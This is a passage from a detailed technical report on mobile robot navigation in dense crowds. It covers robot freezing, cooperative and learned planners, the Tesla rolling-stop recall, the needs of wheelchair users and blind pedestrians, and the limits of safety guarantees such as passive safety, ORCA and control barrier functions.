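The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), describes multi-goal IGP as comparable to human operators at densities near 0.8 people per square metre. The thesis had put the figure near 1, which is shoulder to shoulder. The comparison holds for the time that completed runs took but not for safety, because nobody ever had to stop the robot when a person was driving. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all five of multi-goal IGP's runs ended in an emergency stop.

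The reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre, where the robot hardly moved until people had left. Since this planner couldn't steer round anyone, a full version of the dynamic window approach might have handled somewhat denser crowds. The robot also stood still when blocked, and Trautman thought people found it hard to tell whether it was waiting for them or switched off. Under multi-goal IGP, it kept turning on the spot as it searched for a way out. One customer noticed this and kept stepping round to stay in front of it.

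### Picking a side early

A robot doesn't need a learned model of how people cooperate to make it easier for them to do so. It can, for example, decide early which side it will pass on. *Winding Through* adds a term to a model predictive controller (MPC) that rewards the robot for getting past people and penalizes it for changing sides late.

The term uses the direction of an imaginary line from the robot to the person. As the two pass, this line swings from pointing ahead to pointing behind, anticlockwise if each keeps to the right and clockwise if each keeps to the left. The *winding number* λ is the total rotation divided by a full turn, so a complete head-on pass gives +0.5 or −0.5. For n people in front of the robot, the controller adds a weighted version of this cost:

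Passing = −(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)/n

The reward squares the angle by which the line from the robot to the person rotates, so rotation in either direction counts equally and neither side has an advantage at first. Suppose a person is 2.8 m ahead of the robot and 0.3 m to its left, and a second later will be 1 m ahead. If the robot moves another 0.3 m to the right in that second, the line rotates by about 25°. If it moves 0.3 m to the left to try the other side, the line rotates by only 6°. The reward for staying on the right is therefore about 16 times as large.

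The forecasts still assume constant velocity. In simulations with four people, adding the passing term raised the average smallest distance between the robot and people from 0.80 to 1.09 m when a learned policy controlled the people, and the robot arrived sooner. When ORCA controlled them, the distance rose only from 0.61 to 0.64 m. On a real Honda robot, the method kept farther from people than a reinforcement learning policy did and took about as long. This test had 20 runs per method and did not measure how often the robot froze.

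The people in those runs were three members of the research team, who were told to treat the robot as a walking human. The researchers acknowledge that their strategy relies on cooperation and would struggle with pedestrians who are distracted or in a hurry. In the corridor, a robot that chose a wall early would still depend on the pair moving over.

### Staying out of places where a robot could freeze

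Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, tried to navigate crowds of up to one person per square metre without relying on people to make way. Their robot picks out the pedestrians who are approaching it, predicts where each will be a moment later, and draws the smallest convex outline around those positions. If the robot is heading into this *potential freezing zone* and would come too close to someone, it turns away by a small angle, passing behind the nearest person where it can. A reinforcement learning policy supplies the original course and takes over completely in denser crowds.

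In one simulated test, a pedestrian walked up to the robot from 3 m away and stopped in front of it. The dynamic window approach and two learned policies froze every time, while Frozone never did. But the test involved only one person, and the team didn't report freezing rates for crowds. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached its goal without a collision in 60% of runs, compared with 40% for the dynamic window approach and 10% for the learned policy on its own.

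Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that no robot can always avoid freezing unless people cooperate. Their camera has a range of about 5 m, so if the pair in the corridor approached at 1 m/s, a robot backing away at 0.3 m/s would need a doorway within about 2 m to escape before the pair reached it.

### People who can't see the robot or can't move

A robot that relies on people to make room will sometimes meet someone who doesn't, such as a person reading a phone, walking backwards while carrying a sofa, or using a wheelchair beside a step. Stratton and colleagues found that even people who could see the robot did less to avoid a collision than the robot did.

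Trautman answers that observations eventually outweigh the assumption of cooperation. If someone keeps walking straight, the forecast for that person narrows around a straight path, and the robot goes round. The cafeteria robot usually had time for this because it could stop from 0.3 m/s in about half a second, during which the gap to someone walking toward it at 1 m/s shrinks by less than 0.6 m. If a robot needs two seconds to stop from 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3 m. That robot has to stop counting on the person to make way much earlier, possibly before the person would normally have started to move aside. The cafeteria result is therefore weak evidence about robots at walking pace.

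In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) found that SARL, the attention-based policy trained in simulated crowds, could fail either by taking long detours or by passing too close to people. They removed one pedestrian at a time from a recorded crowd and put a simulated robot in that person's place. After training in a dense simulated corridor, SARL took a path more than 25% longer than the replaced person's in 71% of runs. After training in a sparse one, it seems to have rarely taken such detours, but in 21% of runs it came closer to someone than any two people in the recording had come to each other. With its original training, SARL came that close in 17% of runs, although its designers had seen no collisions in simulation.

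Trautman and Patel blame simulated people who yield too readily. That can't fully explain SARL's result, because in its designers' main test the simulated people couldn't see the robot. The recorded crowd may have differed too much from the five walkers SARL had trained with. The recorded people couldn't react to the robot either, so some of the near misses might not have happened with a live crowd. Trautman and Patel accept this, and suggest using tests on recorded crowds to rule planners out rather than to approve them.

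### Estimating how far each person will bend

Supporters of cooperative planning can reply that the robot doesn't have to assume everyone cooperates equally. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, wrote that a planner is overcautious when it underestimates cooperation and overaggressive when it overestimates it. The proposed remedy is to model each person's *intent*, the path they seem to want, and their *flexibility*, how far they might depart from it. Flexibility is measured by the spread of the person's path distribution.

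Suppose a robot and a pedestrian need another 0.6 m of sideways separation. In a simplified version of the model, each incurs a penalty of x²/(2σ²) for moving sideways by x, where σ is its flexibility. The total penalty is smallest when they share the 0.6 m in proportion to σ². If both have a σ of 0.3 m, each moves 0.3 m, the same equal split that ORCA assumes. If the pedestrian's σ is only 0.1 m and the robot's is still 0.3 m, the pedestrian moves 0.06 m and the robot moves 0.54 m.

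In Trautman and Patel's test, the full version of this planner came closer to people than the human minimum distance in 5% of 181 runs, compared with 24% for the dynamic window approach. Its paths were about as long, on average, as those of the people it replaced. This is a good result for a planner that allows for some people cooperating more than others, but the planner has not been tested around real people.

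The model also treats a wide distribution as flexibility, although the width reflects the planner's uncertainty about where the person will go, rather than the person's willingness or ability to step aside. When someone on crutches has just come round a corner, the planner has few observations of them, so the distribution is wide and the planner counts on them to move. Trautman and Patel call their model of flexibility impoverished and say better ways to represent willingness to compromise must exist. A detector for wheelchairs, crutches and pushchairs could help, with a written rule that sets σ close to zero for anyone it finds. The planner could also estimate cooperation from each neighbour's behaviour, as AVOCADO does, though this too requires time to observe them.

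### Freezing in 2025 and 2026

Newer planners still freeze, although they have more ways to avoid it. The robot in *HiCrowd* froze less when it followed people who were already going its way, both in recorded crowds and in simulated crowds that reacted to it. Following people doesn't help in a corridor where everyone else is coming toward the robot.

In demonstrations of Liu and colleagues' 2025 planner, the robot waited behind a slow walker when there was no room to overtake, and backed away from a pedestrian who deliberately walked at it. Stopping is sometimes the considerate choice, and a planner that never stopped would be worse than one that occasionally froze. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) also addresses freezing, in mixed crowds that the robot can only partly observe.

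*CoopUQ* (October 2026) tested real robots in four indoor settings. In most runs, two robots had to swap places while people walked between them, and nobody told the people to avoid the robots. The robots succeeded in every run with one pedestrian, 94% of runs with two and 88% with three. A comparison method called SCOPE averaged 58% success, partly because it reacted to people only once they had fully emerged from behind obstacles.

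Most of the timeouts happened because the robots were cautious. A robot moving among tables and sofas slowed down or went back and forth when people kept walking nearby. When people surrounded it, it sometimes hit a wall. The non-cooperative robot at Caltech had been at risk of doing much the same more than a decade earlier.

*CoopUQ* suggests letting a robot accept more risk after it has been stuck for a while. That would probably free it from many harmless standoffs. But the people still in front of a robot after a long wait are more likely than others to be unable to move, or not to have noticed it, so the robot would take its biggest risks with them.

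## Whether human behaviour is the right standard for a robot

Trautman meant the cafeteria robot to act like another pedestrian, and human behaviour is also the standard for most planners that learn from recordings of people. But these recordings show only what people usually do, and social compliance may depend instead on what people think a robot should do.

This often won't matter, because people mostly do what others expect of them. It matters when people habitually break a rule, when they expect something different of a robot than of each other, or when the people in the recordings differ from the people the robot meets.

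### A habit that breaks the law

Many drivers slow at a stop sign, see that nobody is coming and roll through. In October 2020, Tesla released an early version of its Full Self-Driving software that could do the same. In January 2022, the company recalled 53,822 cars to disable the function, which violated most US states' laws, according to Motor Authority, a car news site.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, describes a function that engineers had designed to let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop, without stopping completely. The driver had to turn the function on in the settings, and the car had to approach the junction at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Visibility had to be good enough, every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software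 had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla mentions no learned model in its account of the cause, so the car probably did not learn this behaviour from human drivers.

So people who write rules can build in a bad habit too. But because the habit was a separate function, Tesla could remove it quickly. It met the regulator twice that January, decided on the recall the day after the second meeting, and planned to disable the function through a software update within weeks. The function had been available for 15 months, and Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to it.

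A learned driving policy could pick up the same habit of rolling through empty junctions without anyone choosing it. Suppose 60% of the drivers in the training data roll through and 40% stop. A policy that reproduces this mix would roll through 60% of the time, and one that always takes the most common action would roll through every time. To make the car stop, engineers would have to retrain the policy without those examples or add a written rule. A delivery robot that learned from pedestrians who cross empty roads on a red light would need the same correction.

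### Stepping aside at the last moment

People also treat robots differently from how they treat each other. Day and Karamouzas (2023), in *A Study in Zucker*, had six graduate students walk between marked points in a lobby 6 m square, sometimes while a 42 cm tall robot crossed at up to 0.5 m/s. The robot had three controllers. One drove straight ahead without avoiding anyone, one planned using the time to collision, and one was a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

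Day and Karamouzas calculated the time to collision between person and robot at each moment. They then compared how often each value occurred with how often it occurred in random pairs that could not have been reacting to each other. Suppose pairs 0.3 seconds from a collision occur a tenth as often as they would by chance. The *interaction energy* at 0.3 seconds is then proportional to the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. If such pairs never occurred, the energy would be infinite, which would mean that people always avoid getting that close to a collision.

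In an older set of crowd recordings, the energy between pedestrians rises without limit below about 0.3 seconds, but with the robot it levelled off. People were willing to walk towards the robot and step aside very late, which they would hardly do with a stranger. Day and Karamouzas suggest that a small robot can cause only limited social discomfort, and point out that people step over robot vacuum cleaners. The robot's low speed could explain the result equally well, since slow objects are easy to avoid. Either way, a policy trained on people avoiding people would predict that they turn away from a small robot earlier than they do, so the robot might brake when the person was about to step aside.

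The two controllers that tried to avoid people also did not differ significantly from the one that drove straight ahead in their effect on people's speed, travel time, directness or safety. Day and Karamouzas think that people can be unsure what a robot will do when it shares the task of avoiding collisions, whereas they quickly learn to walk round one that never reacts. One participant in the block-tower study had likewise found the robot that ignored people more predictable. Day and Karamouzas had only six participants, though, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

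### Stopping without giving way

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) followed and filmed two commercial cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, around a major European airport. Nobody had set the robots up for an experiment. The researchers picked 40 incidents from six hours of video and analysed 22 short clips moment by moment.

In one clip, a robot stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with a child, who all stopped too. After a few seconds they started to walk round it, but the robot set off again into the mother's new path. She had to pull the child along, almost at a run, to get past. Brown and colleagues call this the *halting problem*, in which people can't tell whether a robot has stopped to let them go first or is stuck.

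In another clip, a robot drove towards the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled and eventually went round the other side of the queue, where a third person had to get out of its way. Outside some toilets, a robot drove between two travellers and their bags.

Brown and colleagues conclude that a robot should join in the small adjustments people continually make for one another, and should recognise a queue or a group as people do. This is an argument for human behaviour as the standard, at least for how the robot responds. They also consider whether the robots were already good enough. The robots mostly avoided collisions, saved the cleaners time and delayed travellers only briefly, but the small frustrations added up, and the cleaners had to supervise the robots and sometimes steer them away by hand.

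The robots' makers had not designed them for this kind of interaction, so the clips are weak evidence of what current planners can do. The researchers also chose revealing clips, so it isn't clear how common such incidents were. They didn't ask the travellers what the robots should have done.

### Whether people want robots to give way more

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) asked people to rate a robot's behaviour. In their first study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 m wide, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a slim robot came the other way at up to 0.33 m/s. Each person met five versions of the robot, which all used the same model predictive controller with constant-velocity prediction but differed in what the robot's movement was meant to make clear.

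Two of the five versions signalled which side they would pass on and adapted to the side the person seemed to be taking. One of these, Social Momentum, uses the rotation of the robot and the person around each other, a measure much like the winding number described earlier. The other aims for a point to one side of the hallway's end. The third version signalled a side picked at random in advance, the fourth signalled only its destination, and the fifth had no signalling term.

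| What the robot signalled | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Passing settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side, adaptive (Social Momentum) | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Side, adaptive (aiming point) | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Side, picked at random | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

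The fourth column gives how long before their closest approach the two were already on courses that would keep their centres at least 0.8 m apart.

Participants usually passed the robot on the same side, doing so in 69% of all encounters, but following this habit did not improve the robot's ratings. The robot that signalled its destination passed on the usual side 81% of the time and was rated the least competent. The robot that picked a side at random did so only 51% of the time, yet it was rated as competent as the robot that signalled nothing, which did so 76% of the time. If every version had the same number of encounters, the two adaptive robots would have averaged just under 70%. A model trained to reproduce the passing side would therefore have learned something that mattered less to these participants than whether the robot responded to them.

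The two robots rated most competent also did the most to avoid collisions, though they still did less than a quarter of the avoiding, partly because such a slow robot can't do much more. This suggests that people would welcome a robot that gave way more. But the adaptive robots also made clear which side they were taking and accommodated the person's choice, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects.

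How a robot gives way seems to matter a good deal. In a pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), a delivery robot controlled by a hidden operator approached ten people in a straight corridor. Participants generally gave the lowest ratings when the robot simply stopped at a set distance, and they apparently had the same trouble with this as the airport travellers. When it kept to one side at a steady speed, some worried that it might suddenly swerve. Swerving abruptly at 2 m or 4 m also made people feel less safe.

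People driving a robot also tend to be cautious. When Jafari and colleagues let a trained operator choose the robot's speed in pilot tests, the operator slowed down so often that the researchers had to set a fixed speed for a fair comparison with the autonomous versions. Demonstrations by remote control may therefore show more considerate behaviour than recordings of the same people walking.

In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) found a sharper split between what people do and what they think is right. They showed 116 people sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. About half imagined themselves as pedestrians and the rest as passengers in the cart. When the cart got stuck behind someone, most pedestrians said they would clear its path. Several explained that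 being followed made them anxious or that they might get hit. Most passengers said the cart should stay behind the person, and 11 wrote that it shouldn't rely on people getting out of the way.

Video from that mall would show people stepping aside, and a model trained on it could learn that driving up behind people is an effective way to get past, even though some of them moved because they were afraid. The answers concern an imagined cart, which at up to 9.5 mph would be far more threatening than a slow indoor robot. Still, the problem is serious for anyone who infers people's preferences from their paths.

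The evidence from these studies favours a robot that moves aside early and visibly over one that stops. None of them compared a robot that did half the avoiding, as another pedestrian might, with one that did nearly all of it.

### Different places and different robots

In *ACME*, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the largest attempt to record more kinds of people, a dataset they collected at eight sites in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore. It contains 29 hours of people steering robots among pedestrians and 43.5 hours of pedestrians tracked from above. The robots include four-legged machines, wheeled service robots and a motorised suitcase.

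People mostly passed each other on the side of the road they drive on. Pedestrians in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left, but less consistently, especially in narrow corridors. People also left less room at their sides in corridors than in open spaces. A robot that had learned from pedestrians in Michigan would often choose the wrong side in Singapore. An explicit "keep left" rule would work better there, but people follow that convention loosely in narrow corridors, where it would be most useful.

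Forecasts also got worse in the new places. Marpally and colleagues trained five predictors on the older ETH and UCY recordings. One of them, MoFlow, had a best-of-20 error of 0.21 m on those recordings and 0.31 m on ACME, where the error for people who were moving was 0.54 m.

It is hard to tell how much of this is cultural. Seven of the sites are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum, where visitors slow down to look at exhibits. All the German recordings come from outdoor areas in Bonn, which may be one reason people there walked fast. Comparing a museum in Japan with a campus path in Germany is weak evidence of how Japanese and German pedestrians behave in a hospital.

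The robot's body also affected when it spoke. Operators in Singapore and Spain could make their robots say one of three phrases. The Singapore robot, a four-legged machine no more than 40 cm tall, said "Attention, robot here" in a wider range of conditions than the 1.33 m robot in Spain did, perhaps because people overlook a shorter robot more easily. A model trained on demonstrations with one robot may therefore learn when that particular robot needs to speak.

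### When two people in a hundred need more room

Marpally and colleagues compare sites and layouts, but not age groups or people with and without disabilities. Day and Karamouzas's six participants were 23 to 30 years old and reported no difficulty walking. Participants in the two hallway studies averaged about 22 years old in the first and 24 in the second, and neither study reports results for wheelchair users, blind pedestrians or children. The suitcase robot in ACME comes from research on guiding blind people, but the people who held it while recording were skilled at getting through crowds, and passers-by reacted mainly to them. There is little evidence on these groups, so the argument that learned models will fail them rests mostly on arithmetic.

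Suppose 98 people in 100 are content for a robot to pass at 0.5 m, and two wheelchair users need 1.2 m because they have to turn before they can move aside. A model that predicts one distance for everyone and minimises the squared error settles on the average:

0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.514 m

The model's average error is less than 3 cm, but it gives both wheelchair users less than half the room they need. Collecting a hundred times as much data from the same population would not change this. A model that could recognise wheelchairs might learn a separate distance for them, but it would have only 2% of the data to learn from, and possibly none if the data came from a campus or laboratory.

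A fixed rule can also fail wheelchair users. A 0.5 m limit protects them no better than the average does. A 1.2 m limit for everyone would protect them but often keep the robot out of narrow corridors. A rule that the robot and the person each do half the avoiding requires a wheelchair user to move sideways, which most wheelchairs can't do.

Some blind people find their way by following a wall with a cane. If the wall is on their left, a robot coming the other way and keeping right will be travelling along the same wall. If the robot stops, it still blocks the person's route. The most successful robots in the hallway study moved aside early, but someone who can't see that movement would get no signal from it.

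An engineer can add exceptions to the rules, such as leaving the wall free for anyone with a white cane. This is more direct than waiting for enough examples to accumulate in a dataset. But it works only if somebody knows the exception is needed and the robot can reliably detect the cane.

### Learning from judgements

Developers of learned models can train them on people's judgments of robot behaviour instead of using human paths as the standard. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, started with 4,427 robot trajectories, of which 182 were real and the rest simulated. Raters watched each one from above and scored it on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". A neural network then learned to predict the score from the robot's movement, its distances to people and objects, and a description of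 its task. Developers could use such a score to compare planners or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Having people rate simulated robots has advantages over recording pedestrians. Simulated robots can behave dangerously without hurting anyone, so the model can be trained on examples of bad behaviour as well as good. Raters can also judge the same movement under different descriptions of the task, such as an urgent delivery or a return to the charger.

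But a model of average opinion can fail a minority just as a model of average behaviour can. To remove careless answers, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues checked whether raters agreed with themselves and with the group, and kept 22 of the 34 who had answered every control question. Six raters had departed too far from the average opinion. A wheelchair user who consistently marked down every robot that passed within a metre could fail the check for agreement with the group. The dataset records each rater's age, gender and country but not disability, so nobody can check whether this happened.

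People watching a video from above may also miss what someone in the robot's path would notice, and even people in its path can miss things. In their second study, Goyal and colleagues had another 45 people listen to a recording and answer questions about it on a phone while they walked. These participants rated Social Momentum, the other adaptive version and the robot without signals about the same. But with Social Momentum, passing was settled 2.35 seconds before the person and robot were closest, compared with 0.81 seconds without signals, and people changed speed less abruptly. A model trained only on the participants' ratings would have learned to treat the three robots as equivalent.

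Developers could record both ratings and movement. Work such as *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) looks for measurements that agree with people's survey answers, but the distracted walkers are a reason to also keep measurements that don't.

### Rules for robots alone

People who write rules can also choose a standard other than human behaviour. They might require a robot to wait for everyone at a doorway, never to come between people and their luggage, or to announce itself at a blind corner. Few people would expect all of this of a pedestrian. Some laws already require robots to yield to people on the pavement.

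An announcement would reach a blind pedestrian or someone looking at a phone, who might not notice the robot changing course. ACME's operators used "Attention, robot here" at doorways and blind corners and when passing distracted people. In a hospital with twenty robots, though, patients might soon hear so many announcements that they ask for the rule to be removed.

Rules designed only for robots can also lead to behaviour that badly confuses people. Braking whenever something is in the way is a sensible safety rule, but it left the airport travellers unsure who should go first. To write better rules, engineers need to know how people interpret a robot's movement and what they expect of it. A learned model of ratings requires much the same information, so both approaches depend on whom the researchers ask.

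Choosing between them would require an experiment with people whom current studies tend to leave out. If 2 in 100 passers-by use a wheelchair, a random sample of 45 people, the size of each hallway study, has a 40% chance of including no wheelchair users. Researchers would have to deliberately recruit enough wheelchair users, blind people and children to report each group's results separately.

Everyone would meet three versions of the same robot, all moving at the same speed. One would copy pedestrians, one would try to earn high ratings, and one would follow rules that apply only to robots. Members of each group who are not participants should help write the rules and supply the ratings beforehand. Otherwise, the test would only show again what happens when developers leave these groups out. Before meeting the robot, participants would say what it ought to do. Afterwards, they would rate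 it, and the researchers would measure how far each person had to slow down or turn aside.

If the version that copied pedestrians did as well as the others in every group, developers could keep using recordings, which are the cheapest data to collect. If it did well only among able-bodied adults, they should stop treating ordinary pedestrian behaviour as the standard. Wheelchair users might also prefer the written rules while most other people prefer the version trained on ratings. More data would not resolve that disagreement, and whoever runs the building would have to decide how much delay to the majority is acceptable.

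## What can be guaranteed about safety among people

People may disagree about how politely a robot should behave, but hardly anyone would accept one that hits them. Many engineers think that explicit rules can guarantee a robot won't hit anyone and that learned models can't. Asselmeier, Zaro and colleagues (2025), for example, write in *Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings* that learned planners lack the safety guarantees of classical ones. Their hand-designed planner steers through the gaps between obstacles, and they prove that its path through a gap is free of collisions under ideal conditions. For planners of this family, those conditions include a robot that sees in every direction, can immediately move in any direction and is a single point.

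A safety proof can be correct and still not apply to any robot in a hospital, because people there may not behave as the proof assumes. A fair comparison of rules and learning therefore has to check the assumptions behind each guarantee against how people behave.

### Why no robot can promise never to be hit

A robot driving at 1.5 m/s needs 0.56 m to stop, even if it brakes immediately at 2 m/s². If it is 0.4 m from a wall and has no time to turn, it can no longer avoid a collision. Roboticists call this an *inevitable collision state*, which *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) defines as a state that leads to a collision within a certain time whatever the robot does next.

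Near a wall, a planner can calculate which states make a collision inevitable and stay out of them. Near people, the calculation depends on what they might do. Few states are inevitable collision states if people always make room, but nearly all are if the planner has to allow for anything a person is physically able to do. A robot with a top speed of 0.3 m/s can't escape someone who walks after it at 1.3 m/s, and even a faster robot eventually reaches the end of the corridor. People can also walk into a parked robot. So no planner, whether written by engineers or trained, can guarantee that a robot will never be hit.

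### Being at rest before contact

Engineers can make a weaker promise, called *passive safety*, that the robot will already be at rest if a collision happens. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves this for a particular controller on a robot that only drives forward, in smooth curves. If everything in the room moved by the same principle, nothing would collide, but a careless or malicious person could still run into the stopped robot.

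The distance a robot needs to stop depends on its speed v, its reaction time t and its braking b:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2b)

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 1.01 m to stop: 0.45 m before the brakes engage and 0.56 m while braking. At 0.3 m/s, a fifth of the speed, it needs 0.11 m, about a ninth of the distance.

That is enough to avoid hitting a wall, but a person keeps moving while the robot brakes. From 1.5 m/s the robot takes 1.05 seconds to stop, and someone walking toward it at 1.3 m/s covers 1.37 m in that time. The robot therefore has to react while they are still 2.38 m apart.

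| Robot's speed | Stopping distance | Gap needed, person walking at 1.3 m/s | Gap needed, person running at 3 m/s | Time to travel 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.11 m | 0.70 m | 1.46 m | 5 min 33 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.55 m | 1.59 m | 2.95 m | 1 min 40 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.01 m | 2.38 m | 4.16 m | 1 min 7 s |

A safety guarantee requires choosing a maximum speed for people, and it fails for anyone who moves faster. If the maximum is 3 m/s, the robot must have stopped before a child running at up to that speed reaches it. But a person running at 3 m/s covers 0.9 m before the robot begins to brake, so the robot would have to stay still whenever anyone was within 0.9 m. It would hardly ever move in a crowd, which is the freezing problem again.

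The margins are also small in the corridor from the start of this report. If the pair shift to the far wall and stay side by side, they leave the robot a gap of 0.6 m. A person who suddenly turned toward the robot could cross that gap in 0.46 seconds, so a passively safe robot could pass at no more than 0.32 m/s. If the pair go into single file, the robot could pass at 1.25 m/s.

A speed limit of 0.3 m/s would satisfy the promise in both cases, but the robot would make about a fifth as many deliveries as at 1.5 m/s. A hospital that needed all the deliveries would have to buy about five times as many robots, and people would have to get around them all.

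### When stopping does harm

A robot can satisfy passive safety and still endanger people, because passive safety treats a stationary robot as safe. Often it is, but a delivery robot that stops halfway across a road is in the path of cars, and one that stops in a doorway can block people who need to leave quickly. A blind person or a running child can fall over a low robot that stopped well before they reached it.

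A stationary robot can at least soften a blow by rolling away from it. In tests described in *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015), a sliding dummy with an effective mass of 9 kg hit a robot at 0.5 m/s. The robot sensed the contact and rolled away, with a target distance of 0.5 m. It tipped over when it was set to react too strongly. A 70 kg person walking at 1.3 m/s has about 50 times as much kinetic energy as the dummy, so the tests are closer to a light bump than to someone walking straight into the robot. Rolling away is also safe only if nobody is standing behind the robot.

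### What ORCA's proof needs

ORCA, which has each party make half of the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision, offers a stronger guarantee, that there will be no contact for a set time ahead, such as two seconds. *SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) explains that this requires everyone to follow the same rule and the robot to perceive everyone's position and velocity exactly. Each party must also be able to adopt its chosen velocity at once, which a robot on ordinary wheels can't do if that means moving sideways.

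Even if everyone complies, a tight crowd can leave no velocity within ORCA's limits. ORCA then picks the velocity that breaks the limits least, and the proof no longer applies. Samavi and colleagues still consider a collision very unlikely, because the robot recalculates long before the two seconds are up.

Simulations suggest how much these conditions matter. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, put an ORCA robot among ten simulated people who also ran ORCA and reacted to the robot. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 99 of 100 runs. In Samavi and colleagues' simulation, everyone also ran ORCA but had to pass through a doorway 1 m wide. With five people, the robot was touching someone in 2% of time steps.

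ORCA did much worse in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026). The robot crossed a 12 m square among 20 people, in a simulator derived from the one in which Liu and colleagues had hidden the robot from the crowd. It collided in 31% of runs with ORCA and in 2% with the study's learned policy, which had no proof of collision avoidance. The policy had trained in that simulator, so the test favoured it, and the crowds in the three studies also differed in density. Still, when the proof behind a rule doesn't apply, the rule can be far more dangerous than a learned model that has no proof.

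Real people also break the conditions. In Stratton and colleagues' block-tower study, they did far less than half of the avoiding.

### Using ORCA only to predict people

Samavi and colleagues' planner, SICNav, uses ORCA to predict how people will react and separate constraints to keep the robot away from them. It is a form of model predictive control (MPC) with one problem nested inside another. The outer problem is to choose the robot's speed and steering for the next second or two, within limits on speed, acceleration and distance from people. The inner problem is to calculate, using ORCA, how each person would respond to that plan. The software solves both together, so the predictions change whenever the plan does. In principle, every plan it accepts keeps the robot at least the minimum distance from each person's predicted position.

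In practice, the team let the planner break its constraints, including the distance limit, at a high penalty so that it would always find a solution. In the doorway simulation with five ORCA-driven people, the SICNav robot was in contact with someone in 1% of time steps, compared with 5% for the same MPC with constant-velocity prediction. It also reached its goal in 6.3 seconds on average instead of 7.5. When the simulated people followed the social force model, which SICNav does not use to predict their movement, contact rose to 2% of time steps.

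The team then did 80 runs with a real robot and up to three people. With three people, the SICNav robot spent an average of 0.36 seconds per run within 0.35 m of the centre of someone's body, and the constant-velocity robot spent 0.77 seconds. With one person, the SICNav robot averaged 0.12 seconds and the constant-velocity robot averaged zero.

Samavi and colleagues argue that the SICNav robot only has to avoid contact for one step of its plan, a quarter of a second, because it can then plan again. In one test, two people walked straight at the robot. It predicted that they would go round it, and when they didn't, it backed away until they stopped. Planning this way works if the robot can stop or retreat within one step. A robot that needs 1.05 seconds to stop could meet the one-step requirement while already in an inevitable collision state, where nothing it does can prevent a collision.

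*Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test in which the robot drove 6.73 km around a university campus in Munich in 1 hour 51 minutes. An operator took over 49 times, about once every 137 m, and 27 of these takeovers were on pavements, which made up less than a third of the distance. The researchers blame this mostly on sensing. The robot couldn't detect downward steps, so its constraints couldn't account for them, and it sometimes tried to drive off the kerb. To plan quickly enough, the software applied ORCA only to the two people likely to collide with the robot soonest and treated everyone else as stationary.

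### Correcting a learned policy's commands

Engineers can also attach a guarantee to a learned policy by checking each command before it reaches the wheels. Asselmeier and colleagues mention *control barrier functions* as one kind of filter that does this. The engineer writes a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

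rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

where γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. The closer it gets, the more slowly it has to go. If the policy's command breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it.

Suppose the robot must stay 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. Let h be the gap minus 0.5 m, and let γ be 1 per second. If the robot drives straight at the person, h falls at the robot's speed, so the speed can't exceed γh. The policy commands 1.5 m/s throughout. When the gap is 3 m, γh is 2.5 m/s and the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 1.5 m it cuts the speed to 1 m/s, and at 0.6 m to 0.1 m/s. The robot never crosses the 0.5 m line and never has to brake harder than 1.5 m/s².

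This result holds however badly the policy was trained, so it is too simple to say that learning is not safe. But the filter depends on how the person moves. If the person walks toward the robot at 1.3 m/s, the robot's speed can't exceed h minus 1.3. The robot has to stop when the gap is 1.8 m and reverse at 0.3 m/s when it is 1.5 m. If it can't reverse any faster, no available command satisfies the condition at smaller gaps. An engineer has to choose h so that this never happens, which amounts to keeping the robot out of inevitable collision states. No robot can avoid those states if people might do anything, so the engineer has to limit what people are assumed to do or settle for passive safety.

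### Setting a margin from past errors

The filter needs to know where people will be, and a learned predictor is sometimes wrong. *Conformal prediction* turns its past errors into a safety margin. Suppose an engineer has 99 measurements of how far the predictor's one-second forecasts were from people's actual positions, and wants a margin that covers 90% of new errors. The rank to use is

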